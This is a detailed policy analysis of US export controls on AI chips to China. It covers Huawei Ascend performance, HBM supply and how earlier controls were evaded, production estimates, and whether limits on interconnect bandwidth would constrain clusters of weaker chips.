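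Huawei's system uses 4.1 times as much power as the NVL72, or about 2.5 times as much per operation. Patel and colleagues think this matters little in China, which is short of chips but has been adding generating capacity quickly.

In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, a 2025 report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Adamson, Khan and colleagues call this kind of system-to-system comparison misleading because anyone can connect several Nvidia racks. They prefer to compare cost per unit of performance and the number of chips a company can make. They have a point, since two NVL72s have 20% more peak speed than one CloudMatrix and use about half the power. A one-to-one comparison mostly reflects how many chips each company chose to put in a system, although the CloudMatrix keeps an advantage for jobs that need more than 72 chips in a single domain.

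### What Ascend systems deliver

Published training results show wide variation in utilisation, even on the same chip.

| Training run | Chips | Model | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, first attempt | About 4,000 Ascend | 718 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 18.9% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, improved | About 6,000 Ascend | Same | 30.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | 384 Ascend 910C | 505 billion, mixture of experts | 19.1% |
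| Sun and colleagues | 64 Ascend 910C | 7 billion, ordinary design | 48.0% |

Between its two Pangu runs, Huawei increased the number of chips by half and utilisation still rose, because engineers had rewritten much of the software that schedules calculations and exchanges. More chips make high utilisation harder to reach, but at a given moment the quality of the software can matter more. (The team's simulations modelled the Ascend 910B, the 910C's predecessor.)

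In the 505-billion-parameter run, the chips spent 65.1% of each step calculating, 31.4% waiting for data exchanges and 3.5% idle for other reasons. Sending tokens to their experts took 19.5% of the step, compared with 2.9% for sharded data parallelism.

Waiting explains less than half of the shortfall, though. Even while calculating, the chips ran at only about 29% of their peak (19.1 ÷ 65.1). To save memory, the run repeated most of its forward calculations, and utilisation figures normally leave out the repeats. According to *TeleChat to Xing4*, the 910C is also weaker in memory bandwidth and at the simple number-by-number arithmetic between the big multiplications. The China Telecom team therefore chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones for its model, and training throughput rose by about 10%.

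At 19.1% utilisation, a Huawei 910C delivers about 135 trillion useful operations a second. In the run that the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes, each Nvidia B300 delivered about 470 trillion, or 21% of a stated peak of 2,250 trillion. At those rates, about 3.5 of Huawei's chips would match one of Nvidia's, compared with 3.2 based on peak speeds alone. The two runs used different models and software, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that utilisation collapses on Ascend hardware at this scale.

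For inference, Zuo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix. They used 96 chips to process prompts and 160 to generate answers. Those 160 chips contain 320 dies, and each die held only one expert.

Each chip in the first group processed 5,655 prompt tokens a second. That is 90% of the published figure for an H100 running the open-source software SGLang, although the 910C's TPP is only a little over three-quarters of the H100's. The higher figure of 6,688 in the paper's summary is a projection that assumes a perfectly even load across the experts. In the second group, each chip generated 1,943 tokens a second, while every user received a new token at least every 50 milliseconds. DeepSeek's own service averaged 1,850 tokens a second per H800.

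Huawei's staff ran these tests on their own product, and a controlled test is easier than a live service with unpredictable users. Still, one 910C roughly matched one H100 or H800 on this model. The large domain probably helped because it let the engineers give every expert its own die without sending tokens over a slow network.

### Larger systems since 2025

Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes with the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, uses a newer chip and can join up to 8,192 of them. At an AI conference in summer 2026 Huawei displayed a version with 1,024 chips and a stated peak of one exaflop (1,000 petaflops) at 8 bits, 陶 reported. The TPP per chip follows:

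1,000,000 ÷ 1,024 × 8 ≈ 7,800

On these figures, the newer chip has a lower TPP than the 910C, though still well above 4,800, and Huawei compensates by using far more chips. The full-size system would have 21 times as many chips in a domain as the CloudMatrix 384 and a peak of about 8 exaflops, roughly that of 4,000 H100s. Huawei Cloud began renting Ascend 950 clusters to customers outside China on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

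Huawei has also announced clusters of 15,488 chips with 120 exaflops, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Such totals depend heavily on bit length. The Atlas 950's peak doubles when the chips switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, while its TPP stays the same. These are all announced peaks, and the 910C results above suggest that a large mixture-of-experts training run might reach a fifth to a third of those peaks.

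American companies build this way as well. Google's TPU v5p, from 2023, has a peak of 459 trillion 16-bit operations a second, less than half the H100's, but Google connects 8,960 of them in one system, or "pod". Between 2017 and 2025, the peak of a pod grew about 3,600-fold, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). Faster chips contributed a factor of about 100 and larger pods a factor of about 40. Google made its chips bigger and also used more of them by choice, since it had access to the best factories throughout.

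### The price of splitting performance over more chips

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia mixes up two things, the cost of using more chips and the cost of using worse ones. Adamson and colleagues came close to isolating the first. In 2025 Nvidia was reportedly planning a chip for China called the B30A, with one die and four stacks of HBM where its flagship B300 has two dies and eight stacks. It would have had half the B300's processing speed and half its memory bandwidth. (It was not designed to fit under the thresholds. With an estimated TPP of 30,000, it would have needed a licence.)

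The researchers estimated what a cluster of B30As would cost if it had the same total speed and memory bandwidth as a cluster of B300s:

- Servers would cost 1.1 times as much, because the buyer needs twice as many at about 55% of the price.
- Networking would cost twice as much, because twice as many chips need connections.
- Energy would cost 0.8 times as much, judging by the power use of earlier cut-down servers.

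In a typical frontier training cluster, servers account for 71% of the cost, networking for 19% and energy for 10%:

0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24

So halving each chip's performance raises the cost of the cluster by about a quarter, or "around 20%" in the report's summary. The estimate assumes equal utilisation, which seems reasonable for chips with the same balance of speed and memory bandwidth. It is more sensitive to Nvidia's pricing. The B30A's reported price was $22,500, or 42% of the B300's $53,000. If the B30A were priced at exactly half the B300, the same method would give an extra cost of about 38%.

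The method also works for the H20, using prices and power figures that Adamson and colleagues collected for H20 and H200 servers. It takes 6.7 H20s to match the processing speed of one H200, and an H20 cluster as fast as an H200 cluster would cost about three times as much. Its network alone would cost more than the entire H200 cluster.

A buyer who only wants the same memory bandwidth needs 1.2 H20s for each H200, and the cluster would cost a little over half as much. Cutting the H20's processing speed to 15% of the H200's therefore made training much more expensive for a Chinese buyer, but probably left the H20 a bargain for generating answers.

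### Tasks that suit many weak chips

Weaker chips can replace stronger ones most easily when the task is serving many users. Once a group of chips is big enough to hold the model and answer at an acceptable speed, the operator can add more groups, each with its own copy of the model. The groups hardly need to communicate, so ten thousand of them deliver close to ten thousand times as much output as one. Utilisation within each group depends on its links and memory, but it does not fall as the number of groups grows.

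Generating training data is similar. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer uses the scored attempts to improve it. The China Telecom team ran the attempts and the training on separate pools of chips. The training pool must periodically send the other pool a new version of the model, but a single 50-gigabyte-a-second link could carry all 285 billion parameters at 16 bits in about 11 seconds. If some attempts come from a slightly outdated version, the software records this and either corrects for it or discards those attempts.

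*Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the supply of finished attempts can also limit how fast the training pool works. A developer with a few strong chips and many weak ones could therefore use the weak ones for the attempts and keep the strong ones for training. Small experiments are just as easy to divide among chips, because separate test runs don't need to exchange data. Adamson and colleagues think leading companies now use most of their computing power for model development on internal research rather than the final training of released models.

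A single large training run is harder to divide among weaker chips, particularly for mixture-of-experts models and developers with tight deadlines. A developer who can accept a longer run can use fewer chips and give each one more work, which usually raises utilisation. With a fixed deadline, a developer whose model would need 10,000 strong chips has to synchronise 30,000 or more weak ones, which adds stalls, breakdowns and network connections.

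Giving an individual user fast answers is also difficult with weaker chips. When Zuo and colleagues cut the time allowed per token from 50 milliseconds to 15, output per chip fell from 1,943 tokens a second to 538, and the number of users each chip could serve at once fell from about 97 to about 8. DeepSeek-R1 has 61 layers that each token must pass through in order, so the chips have only a few tenths of a millisecond for each layer, including the exchanges between experts. Adding more groups of chips would let the operator serve more people at that speed, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for any of them.

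## Chinese-made chips: what the US rules reach and what they do not

A CloudMatrix 384 contains 768 logic dies and about 3,000 stacks of HBM. In practice, no US threshold limits how fast those chips may be or how many Huawei can sell to customers in China. But Huawei depends on other companies for most of the parts. Patel and colleagues found that, as of April 2025, most of the dies came from TSMC in Taiwan and most of the memory from Samsung in South Korea. The Chinese factories that could take over from TSMC relied on American, Dutch and Japanese machines. US rules can reduce the number of supernodes Huawei can build by making the dies, memory and machines harder to get.

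### The TSMC dies

Two rules should have kept TSMC's advanced dies away from Huawei. Since 2020 TSMC has needed a US licence to make chips that Huawei designed, and since October 2022 it has also needed one to send any chip above the 3A090 thresholds to China, whoever designed it. Huawei got around both by buying through another company. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC supplied 2.9 million dies in all, enough for 800,000 of the older Ascend 910B, which has one die, and 1.05 million of the 910C, which has two.

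These dies were fast enough for the thresholds to cover them. Based on the published peaks for the 910C, each of its dies has a TPP of between 4,800 and about 6,250, so a single die reaches the limit. But foundries struggle to work out a chip's TPP from its design file, and the Bureau of Industry and Security later noted that a contract can forbid them to analyse the file. Foundries therefore depended heavily on what the customer told them.

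As a rough check, BIS told foundries in October 2023 to treat an order as suspicious if the product had more than 50 billion transistors and contained HBM. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors can also exceed the thresholds. The check also worked badly for bare dies, which have no HBM until someone packages them. A customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and pay a different company to turn them into a faster product.

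On 15 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded by announcing a new rule for foundries and adding Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence*, 2025). Suppliers need a licence to provide US-controlled goods to companies on this list. Patel and colleagues also reported that TSMC was fined $1 billion, which remains unconfirmed, and mentioned a rumour that Huawei was still getting wafers through another intermediary.

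This rule presumes that any logic die from the 16/14-nanometre generation onwards, whatever its destination, is a 3A090.a chip unless a trusted designer vouches for it or the packager attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security calculates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit on a square millimetre. A 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million, so a package reaches the limit with about 330 mm² of logic, well under half the area of an H100's die. The foundry already knows the die's area, so this measure relies less on the customer's honesty than TPP does.

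The attestation is valid only if the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, or if one of 24 approved packaging companies does. This makes it much harder to order small dies and combine them later. For packages without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS also published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. Until April 2026, designers in Taiwan and allied countries did not need to be on the list if their foundry reported to BIS every quarter which of these chips they had bought and how many. After that, under the original timetable, they had to apply.

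### Chipmaking equipment

The foundry rule does little to stop Chinese factories from making dies for Huawei. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, already produces 7-nanometre chips, and the United States tries to limit its output by restricting the machines it can buy.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expanded these restrictions with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Under this rule, a foreign-made tool can need a US licence if it contains even one chip made with US technology. One part covers certain advanced tools going to China. Another covers a longer list of tools and parts going to companies that BIS has singled out for their role in advanced chipmaking. In January 2025 BIS extended the second part to any factory in China that makes advanced logic or memory chips, whether or not BIS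 had named the owner.

As written, this covers almost every tool made outside China, but BIS exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries that have their own controls. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), Japanese and Dutch companies can still sell China older immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with deep ultraviolet light. By exposing each layer several times, a factory can use these machines to make finer patterns than they were designed for, but this slows production and causes more defects.

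The equipment rules mostly raise the cost of Chinese dies and reduce the number of working dies per wafer. The research group Epoch AI likewise concluded that the controls make it more expensive for China to produce chips on the scale that frontier AI requires. The controls have not stopped SMIC from growing. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis projected, in what it called a conservative estimate, that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories, and the controls do not cover all of them.

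SMIC has found it harder to improve its chips than to make more of them. Huawei's main new chip for 2026, the Ascend 950PR, is still made on a 7-nanometre-class process and has a lower TPP than the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make fast chips in large numbers, and that TSMC may have made nearly all the 910B and 910C dies. Huawei may also have accepted a slower chip because it planned to put up to 8,192 of them in one system.

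### Memory, and how to ship it attached to something else

The December 2024 rule also created entry 3A090.c, for HBM. It covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its package, which every HBM stack then in production did. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used bandwidth per unit of area so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. Unlike the density test for processors, which stops applying below a TPP of 1,600, this one has no floor. BIS presumes it will refuse a licence if the buyer is Chinese.

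Chinese companies had time to prepare. US officials had signalled the controls for nine months, and the rule BIS published on 2 December gave exporters until the end of the month to comply. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and Baidu had already stockpiled 6 million stacks from Samsung, and that Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the final month. At eight stacks per 910C, 13 million is enough for about 1.6 million chips.

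The rule also exempted memory from 3A090.c if it shares a package with a logic chip and the package's "dominant function" is processing. BIS reasoned that the existing limits on TPP and performance density would cover such products. But those limits do not account for memory, so a package with plenty of HBM and a very slow processor could pass every test.

Patel and colleagues described in April 2025 how companies were taking advantage of this. CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's sole distributor of HBM in Greater China, shipped an older generation of the memory to Faraday, a Taiwanese chip-design company. Faraday had the packaging firm SPIL mount the memory next to a cheap 16-nanometre logic die, then sent the packages to China, where buyers could unsolder the memory and use it in AI chips. Patel and colleagues think the solder was deliberately weak and easy to melt. They did not estimate how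 many stacks reached China this way, but noted that CoAsia's revenue jumped after the controls took effect.

They considered the shipments technically legal. That seems debatable, since processing is hardly the main function of a package built to be taken apart. But an exporter checking the specifications would have found nothing that required a licence.

By February 2026 this trade seemed to have stopped, according to AI Frontiers, which noted that revenues at the companies involved had returned to normal. It still urged BIS to investigate those companies and to warn packaging firms about orders for memory that could easily be removed. The exemption also has ordinary uses. Nvidia's H200, for example, carries a generation of HBM that BIS would almost certainly not let a Chinese company buy separately.

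### The guidance on using Ascend chips

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies everywhere, in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, that using Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips could violate US law. General Prohibition 10 bars people from buying, selling, financing, servicing or using a product subject to US export rules if they know that someone has broken those rules in connection with it.

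BIS argued that US software or equipment had very likely been used to design or make any Chinese-designed chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds. The designer would therefore probably have needed a licence to send its design files to the foundry, and the foundry would have needed another to deliver the chips. According to BIS, this is true even if both companies are in China.

By this reading, Huawei needs US permission to have the 910C made in China, but BIS has little means of enforcing that there. The guidance has more effect on companies that do business with the United States and might otherwise buy or rent Ascend chips. It probably also applies to foreign customers of the Ascend 950 clusters that Huawei Cloud began renting out in November 2026. BIS did not name the 950, but it called its list illustrative, and the chip is well above the limit.

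BIS also used the per-chip thresholds to decide which Chinese-made chips its guidance covers. If a Chinese company built a supernode entirely from chips below the 3A090 thresholds, the guidance's presumption that someone had broken the law would not apply, however powerful the whole system was.

### Wafers, good dies and memory

Huawei has shown that it can compensate for slow chips by connecting a lot of them. The United States can therefore do more to limit its total computing power by reducing the number of chips it can finish than by keeping each one slow. For a given chip, two calculations set the maximum:

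logic limit = wafers × good dies per wafer ÷ dies per chip × share of packages that work

memory limit = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip × share of packages that work

Huawei can finish only as many chips as the lower of the two allows. Here is a rough example for the 910C in 2026, with these assumptions:

- SMIC gives Huawei 10,000 wafers a month for these chips, a sixth of its forecast capacity.
- Each die has an area of about 700 mm², so about 75 fit on a wafer, and 40% of them work.
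- Chinese factories produce 7 million HBM stacks, which is AI Frontiers' estimate and a very uncertain one.
- Huawei has no foreign memory left, and 70% of finished packages work.

A year's supply is 120,000 wafers with 30 good dies on each:

logic limit = 120,000 × 30 ÷ 2 × 0.7 = 1,260,000 chips

memory limit = 7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7 = 612,500 chips

Huawei would finish about 610,000 chips and have 1.85 million good dies left over. At a TPP of 12,500 each, those chips would match the total TPP of about 480,000 H100s and fill nearly 1,600 CloudMatrix systems. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

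| Change | Logic limit | Memory limit | Chips finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 million | 0.61 million | 0.61 million |
| Twice as many wafers | 2.52 million | 0.61 million | 0.61 million |
| Only 20% of dies work | 0.63 million | 0.61 million | 0.61 million |
| Twice as much HBM | 1.26 million | 1.23 million | 1.23 million |

In this example, SMIC could lose half its good dies without reducing the number of finished chips, but every extra million HBM stacks would let Huawei finish another 87,500 chips, enough for about 230 CloudMatrix systems. That is why the stockpile and the removable memory mattered so much.

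Huawei could also put fewer memory stacks on each chip. Using four instead of eight would let it make twice as many chips with the same memory and use up most of its spare dies. Total processing speed would double but total memory bandwidth would stay the same, so the change would help with training much more than with generating answers.

Memory may not remain the tighter limit. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease as Chinese production grows towards 2030. The number and quality of the dies, and the equipment rules, would then matter more.

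### How many chips can Huawei make?

Published production figures for 2026 range from about 600,000 chips to "a few million". The lower figure comes from a 2025 Bloomberg report on Huawei's plans. Huawei intended to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, which relays the report. The same Bloomberg report put the whole Ascend range at up to 1.6 million dies, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Each 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 910Cs.

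The higher number comes from the US government. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* cites another Bloomberg report, from December 2025, that US officials had concluded Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026. The report relied on a single unnamed person and did not explain how the officials reached their figure. The officials had been considering whether to allow H200 sales to China, and a strong Huawei was an argument for allowing them.

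If "a few" million means three million, SMIC would have to supply about 24,000 wafers a month at the yields in the example above. That is 40% of its forecast capacity, which is conceivable. But three million working chips would need 24 million stacks of HBM, nearly twice the stockpile from before the ban. The officials may have been thinking of how many dies SMIC could produce, or they may have expected far more memory to reach Huawei than outside analysts do.

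McGuire opposed the H200 decision and set out to show that Huawei was not catching up. In a scenario generous to Huawei, he doubled the highest public estimates of its production, to 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. He assumed that Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips in 2025 and 50% more in each of the next two years. Huawei's total computing power was still about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The share falls because Nvidia's chips get much faster while Huawei's 950 is slower than the 910C.

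McGuire's percentages depend partly on the choice of TPP as the measure. Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips get their TPP of about 60,000 from 4-bit calculations, and they rate no more than about 40,000 at 16 bits. Combining his 2025 production figures with 16-bit speeds gives Huawei a share of a little over 6%, which is still small.

McGuire's and the officials' numbers are closer than they appear. In his generous scenario, Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026, half of them 950s. Three million 910Cs would have nearly twice as much total TPP. Production at the officials' figure would matter a lot for China's own supply of computing power, but it would still provide only about 7% of the total TPP McGuire expects from Nvidia.

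More recent reports are closer to the low end. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Huawei was aiming for about 750,000 of its 950PR chips that year and would probably still fall short of demand. It is unclear whether these were to replace the planned 910Cs or add to them. The 950PR has a TPP of about 7,800, so 750,000 of them would have less total computing power than 600,000 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even counting stockpiled and smuggled HBM and slower substitutes. It thinks the share could stay around 1% through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese HBM.

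| Source | Figure for 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf News | 600,000 910Cs | Huawei's reported plan in 2025 |
| AI Frontiers | About 600,000 chips | Chinese HBM only, eight stacks per chip |
| Tom's Hardware | 750,000 950PRs | Huawei's reported target in 2026 |
| McGuire, median | 1 million chips, under 3% of Nvidia's computing power | High end of public estimates, plus growth |
| McGuire, generous | 2 million chips, 4% | Twice the median |
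| Epoch AI | Under 4% | Chinese, stockpiled, substitute and smuggled memory |
| US officials, in Tom's Hardware | "A few million" 910Cs | Not published |

Sales give a rough check on these figures. Huawei said at an event in September 2026 that it had deployed more than 1,000 910C supernodes. If each is a full CloudMatrix, they contain at least 384,000 chips. That fits the lower estimates for 2025 and 2026 fairly well, though Huawei also sells 910Cs in smaller systems. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the same event that it could not keep up with demand.

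Other Chinese chip companies may not add much to the national total. Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon, a smaller rival, was aiming for about 500,000 accelerators in 2026. But Cambricon needs the same scarce HBM and also depends on SMIC, which has to divide its advanced wafers between AI chips and smartphone processors.

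## Limits on interconnect and scale-up domain size

US rules make it harder for Huawei to finish chips, but they do not limit how it connects the ones it has. From October 2022 to October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did limit the connections of the chips that Nvidia sold to China. A chip needed a licence only if it was fast and also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links so that it could keep selling, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek later trained a leading model on those chips.

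### The 600-gigabyte test

The original version of entry 3A090 covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its speed times its bit length had to reach 4,800, and its "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs" (as quoted in Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*) had to be at least 600 gigabytes a second. The rate counted traffic in both directions but not traffic to the chip's own working memory.

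Nvidia's A100 was just over the limit on processing speed and had exactly 600 gigabytes a second of bandwidth over NVLink, the company's fast connection between chips. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia introduced the A800, an A100 with a third of its NVLink bandwidth switched off. The H800 followed in 2023. In the table, "all connections" includes NVLink and the PCIe port that connects a chip to its host computer and network card.

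| Chip | TPP | NVLink (GB/s) | All connections (GB/s) | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 664 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 464 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 1,028 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 528 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 1,028 | No | No |

Only chips that met both conditions were restricted, so the rule set no limit on the speed of a chip with slower links. Nvidia could have sold China a chip ten times as fast as the H100 if it had kept the chip's links below 600 gigabytes a second.

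In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the link test and added performance density. It wanted to simplify the calculation and to cover chips below the old limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". One exporter had asked how to add up the transfer rate over all inputs and outputs. BIS replied that it was keeping that parameter, but the new criteria in the same document do not include it.

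The 2023 rule dropped the test for interconnect bandwidth, so Nvidia no longer had a reason to slow the links on its chips for China. The H20 has the same 900 gigabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth as the H100. Relative to processing speed, that is 15 times as much as the H800 had, so in this respect the rule made it easier to combine many weak chips.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 on slower links

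The best evidence on the old test comes from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which appeared more than a year after BIS dropped the test. The report describes how DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them used for each token. The main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took less than two months.

Inside a server, each H800 could send 200 gigabytes a second to the other seven chips, or about 160 in practice. Its network card, which connected it to other servers, could send 50 gigabytes a second, or about 40 in practice. DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so a lot of the traffic had to use the slower network. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating.

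DeepSeek reduced the problem in several ways:

- It did without tensor parallelism. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, give the limited NVLink bandwidth as the reason.
- It limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The system sends a token's data across the network once per server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips.
- It sent tokens to their experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved that part of the traffic.
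- It wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which pairs the forward work on one piece of text with the backward work on another, so that the chips can calculate for one while exchanging data for the other.

The earlier example of a layer shared by eight strong chips shows why tensor parallelism was unattractive. With an H800's links, the exchange takes about 2.4 milliseconds instead of 1.0, so the whole layer takes 50% longer unless some of the exchange overlaps with computation.

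The clearest cost was inside the chip. An H800 has 132 processing units, and DeepSeek reserved 20 of them for moving data. Those units can't help with the big multiplications while they do this. If full-speed links had freed all 20, training would have been about 132 ÷ 112 = 1.18 times as fast. DeepSeek priced its 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each, or $5.6 million in total, so the saving would have been about $850,000. (The total leaves out earlier research and test runs.)

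That estimate is probably too high in one way, because H100 clusters also use processing units to move data. But it could be too low in another, because DeepSeek might have found a faster way to divide the work with full-speed links. Nobody has published results from the same run on H100s, so the actual performance loss is unknown.

Utilisation does not suggest a large loss. Zhao and colleagues report that each chip delivered 432 trillion useful operations a second, or 43.7% of its 16-bit peak. A stricter count of the attention calculations gives 38.9%. Both percentages overstate utilisation somewhat, because DeepSeek did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high and 432 trillion is 22% of it. Still, the B300 run described earlier delivered about 470 trillion per chip on far newer hardware, though with a different model.

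DeepSeek also had to spend engineering time working around the slower links. Its staff wrote custom low-level instructions to control how the chips moved data. But a company has to do most of this work only once, and DeepSeek has since released its communication software for others to use.

### Would a stricter limit have worked?

The 2022 test slowed only one of a cluster's two networks, the NVLink connections within each server. DeepSeek gave each server eight 400-gigabit network cards, which Zhao and colleagues describe as compensation for the slower NVLink, but a standard H100 server has the same eight cards. DeepSeek's four-server limit on routing would also make sense on H100s, because their NVLink is nine times as fast as the network card, compared with four times on DeepSeek's chips.

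If BIS had banned fast links and left Chinese buyers with only the network cards, a token might have had to cross the network eight times, once for each expert, instead of four. The exchanges would have taken up to twice as long as the calculations, and DeepSeek could no longer have hidden them behind the calculations. Training might have taken about twice as long. DeepSeek could have made up for that with twice as many chips, if it could get them.

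Chip supply may have been a bigger constraint than interconnect. DeepSeek designed its network to connect up to 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that it deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

V3 is also weak evidence about much larger clusters. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) simulated the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which has no separate experts. Halving the bandwidth between servers made no difference with up to 2,048 chips, but with 4,096 the best arrangement ran 1.64 times slower. The simulation kept the amount of text per training step fixed as the cluster grew. DeepSeek's cluster was about as large as the largest simulated cluster that showed no slowdown, though DeepSeek used a different model and its bandwidth limit applied inside the servers.

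A severe enough limit on interconnect bandwidth does reduce aggregate performance. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) modelled the training of a one-trillion-parameter model on 8,000 satellites, with far less bandwidth between them than in a data centre on the ground. Performance fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

Slow connections do more damage when the aim is to give each user fast answers. Zhao and colleagues calculated an upper limit for V3 with one expert on each chip and 32 tokens at a time:

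3 bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers ÷ 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds

The 3 bytes are one on the way out and two on the way back. The chips alternate between two batches, so each of the 61 layers takes twice that time. This comes to 14.8 milliseconds per token, or 67 tokens a second for each user. If all the chips were in one scale-up domain with the links of Nvidia's NVL72, the limit would be about 1,200 tokens a second. Both figures are theoretical.

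An H100 cluster with the same network cards would also have a limit of 67, because the bottleneck is the connection between servers, which the 2022 rule did not restrict.

### Interconnect criteria still in the rules

A few provisions still refer to link speed:

- Entry 3A991.p covers chips that perform 8 trillion operations a second or have 150 gigabytes a second of external bandwidth, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*. BIS created it in October 2022 and made only a conforming change in 2023. Recent phone chips are fast enough to meet the first criterion. The entry requires licences for countries such as Iran and North Korea, but not for ordinary sales to China.
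- Entry 4A003.g, which predates the AI chip rules, covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of several computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes a second each. A modern network card is 25 times as fast, but the entry exempts network cards, along with passive cables and connections inside a computer.
- The January 2026 rule for chips such as the H200 requires exporters to report each chip's interconnect bandwidth. An independent American laboratory has to confirm the figure before shipment.

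The January rule sets no maximum for interconnect bandwidth. The H200 has 1,028 gigabytes a second over all connections and would have failed the old test. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines interconnect bandwidth nearly as it did in 2022, but the definition now explicitly includes the port to the host computer and excludes links between dies in one package. The April 2025 letter restricting the H20 applied only to Nvidia and also mentioned interconnect bandwidth.

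BIS already has a definition and a testing procedure, so it could add a ceiling without much new paperwork, but deciding where to set it is harder.

### A new bandwidth ceiling

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes restricted bandwidth as one condition under which the United States could let chips be exported. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 possible mechanisms, found no published quantitative analysis of what a workable threshold would be.

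The form of the rule matters as much as the number. Here is how three versions would treat chips that Nvidia has sold or offered to China:

| A chip needs a licence if it has | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more, and 600 GB/s or more | No | No | Yes |
| 600 GB/s or more, at any TPP | No | Yes | Yes |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, and 300 GB/s or more | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The version in the middle row would disrupt a lot of ordinary trade. A server processor with 128 PCIe 5.0 lanes can exchange about 1,000 gigabytes a second with other devices, and large network switches handle far more. BIS would therefore also need to set a minimum processing speed, as in the last row.

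Nvidia could then sell an H20 with slower links. If it kept the full PCIe port, about 86 gigabytes a second in each direction would remain for NVLink. In the shared-layer example, eight such chips would need 11.8 milliseconds to calculate a layer and 5.5 milliseconds to exchange the results. The exchange would take about 0.5 times as long as the calculation, compared with 0.6 times for eight H100s with full-speed links.

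A fixed bandwidth ceiling therefore limits fast chips much more than slow ones. The H20 computes so slowly that it does not need very fast links, at least in groups of eight. The ceiling would constrain a buyer who split each layer across 50 H20s, but mostly not one who ran many groups of eight in parallel. To stop buyers from combining large numbers of weak chips, BIS would have to set the ceiling far below 300 gigabytes a second.

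A manufacturer could also put more dies in one package, because links inside a package do not count. But that would raise the chip's TPP, so the existing thresholds limit how many it could add.

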